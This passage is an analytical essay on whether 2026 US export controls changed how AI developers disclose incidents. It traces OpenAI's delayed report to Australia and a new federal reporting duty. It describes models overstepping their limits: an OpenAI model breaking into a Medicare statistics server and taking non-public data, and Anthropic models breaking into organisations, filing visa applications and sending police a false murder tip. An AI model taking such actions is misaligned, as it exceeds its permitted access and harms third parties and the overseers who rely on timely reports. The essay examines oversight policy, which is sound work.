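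It is less clear that the government learned much more than before. CAISI was already testing models before release under voluntary agreements, and OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since the Biden administration. The June order may have changed what officials could do about a bad result more than how often they received one. CAISI also has only $10 million a year and no permanent head, which limits how much it can examine.

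Information about the weakness that led to the export controls came from a researcher at Amazon, not from a government test, and Reddie's account gives no sign that Anthropic had volunteered it. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had the opportunity to find the weakness and a reason not to report it. In the Ranbaxy and Volkswagen cases, authorities also depended on people outside the official process.

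The public learned a good deal about dangerous incidents from the developers and from the organisations whose systems the models had entered. These accounts show a model's behaviour only after something has gone wrong, so they don't replace a report that compares several models by the same method before release.

### Did the controls teach developers to keep quiet?

The other reading is that the June controls gave developers a reason not to disclose weaknesses. Anthropic lost the use of two leading products for nearly three weeks because of a flaw that it considered minor and common. A developer that found a similar flaw in its own model might fix it quietly or, worse, stop looking for flaws.

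Companies could also have concluded from the controls that they should disclose flaws. Officials learned of the flaw from Amazon, so Anthropic would not have protected itself by staying silent. A company that expects outsiders to find its weaknesses does better to report them first, with a plan to fix them. But it could also give fewer outside researchers early access to its models, which would make such reports less likely and flaws harder to find.

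The two companies' next actions partly support the more hopeful interpretation. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models, the earliest in April. If the June controls had frightened the companies into silence, these are the incidents they would have been most likely to withhold.

OpenAI's disclosure is the weaker evidence. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and would probably have kept looking for the culprit, so OpenAI's role would probably have become known even if it had stayed silent. Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence because its incidents were older and less public. But it came nine days after OpenAI's, when many people were asking whether other companies' models had done the same. Disclosure was also less damaging to Anthropic because a competitor had just admitted to a worse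 problem.

### Eighty-three days to tell Australia

The best-documented delay involves Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI model with fewer safeguards than the public versions was researching medical spending. It broke into a website that publishes Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government released in November. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach during a review of billions of past test and training runs. OpenAI wrote to the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and 29 days after recording it.

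The first 54 of those days look like ignorance rather than concealment, so only the 29 days bear on OpenAI's honesty. During the 54 days, OpenAI did not know what its model had done because nobody had examined the logs. That is a serious failing in a company that runs such models, but it would have happened whatever the government had done to Anthropic a week earlier.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He said it had since learned to inform people even when its information was partial, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email.

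In the email, OpenAI disclosed fairly candidly that one of its models had found a way to make the server carry out instructions and had read parts of the server's internal files. But OpenAI called this a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to an address for tips from the public, where the agency's staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach only nine days after the email, so the Australian government's own procedures added to the delay.

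OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra during the 29 days, when news of the breach would have been unwelcome. No published evidence shows that this affected when the company disclosed the breach. Fear of American export controls is also a doubtful explanation for the silence, because the company eventually told a foreign government that had no power over its American releases. A slow internal process and reluctance to be embarrassed would be enough to explain it.

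OpenAI has since disclosed much more. Kwon said it had told over 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its models. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day on a search of its records, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the search goes back to November 2025. A company determined to avoid bad news would not pay for such a search. But OpenAI started the review that found the Medicare breach only after the Hugging Face affair became public, which suggests that exposure, more than any reporting rule, prompted the review.

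### A duty to report, without a stated penalty

Anthropic was slow to disclose some incidents involving its models. On 8 October it told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 19 visa applications through a public website in August, and another in May. None of the applications went any further. The next day it published a report that confirmed several incidents but did not name the systems affected, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* reports that one of the company's models also sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder, and that the company took more than two months to tell them.

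The table sets out the timing of the incidents for which dates are available.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | July | Shortly before disclosure | 21 July, after the victim had announced the break-in |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | Not clear | 30 July |
| OpenAI's model and Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
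| Anthropic's model and visa forms | May and August | Not clear | 8 October |

The third column matters most for judging concealment, but it has the most gaps. If a company reports an incident two months after it happened, the company may have hidden it for two months or learned of it that morning. Australia has a firm date for when OpenAI knew only because a senator asked for the documents.

On 9 October the White House's new AI task force announced that companies must report and repair security incidents involving their models, and called this a national security obligation. Aydogan notes that the statement gave no penalties or means of enforcement. TRT Haber adds that the task force warned companies it would not tolerate late reports.

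The arrangement gives companies mixed incentives. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the task force is also considering how existing liability laws could hold AI companies to account, and one of its vice-chairs is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC enforces consumer protection law and has opened an investigation into several leading developers. A company that fully reports an incident to the task force may therefore be helping to build a case against itself, while the penalty for not reporting is unknown.

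Lawyers advising such a company would probably suggest a short report. The EPA's amnesty for chemical companies addressed this problem by setting a low, fixed penalty in advance for each late study. The task force could offer something similar, or promise not to use a prompt report in enforcement. The FTC can also demand documents, which makes a misleadingly short report riskier.

Australia is considering its own duty to report, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome one. A company may sincerely prefer a clear rule to a public argument over whether it reported too slowly, but supporting a law that seems likely to pass is also an easy way to repair a reputation.

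### What so few cases cannot show

The two readings are compatible, since the government may have learned more about models before release while developers became more careful about what they wrote down. Nearly all the evidence concerns two companies over about six months, which is too little to tell how much of either happened.

There is no good baseline. Developers disclosed more serious incidents after June than before, but by then their models were more capable and the companies had started to search old records. The number of reports might therefore have risen even if the controls discouraged disclosure. The best evidence that they did would be a danger that a developer decided not to report, which outsiders would not see.

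American policy has also changed too often for companies to have learned a stable lesson from it. The government went from export controls in June to a voluntary accord on internal controls and audits, which six companies signed in September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a light approach. The duty to report came ten days after the accord. A developer deciding in November whether to disclose a weakness could not have known which of these policies officials would follow.

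Developers might behave quite differently under a statutory regime, especially if admitting a flaw led to conditions rather than a sudden ban. The American episodes are better evidence about improvised control than about statutory licensing. The Chinese system is statutory, but it mostly tests something else.

Neither country has tested whether developers tell the truth about their aims. American officials seem to have concentrated on how well the models could hack and who would get access to them. OpenAI's list of preview partners was probably the closest thing to a statement of a model's intended users, and it covered only the first weeks. Nobody appears to have asked either company, as a condition of release, what it planned to build next.

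Better evidence may arrive soon. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). For each incident, the auditors could record when the model acted, when staff noticed and when the company told anyone. With those dates from several companies, researchers could see whether reporting slowed after a penalty. But the auditors' reports will go to a committee of each company's board, and the terms Baker Botts describes don't require anyone to share them outside the company.
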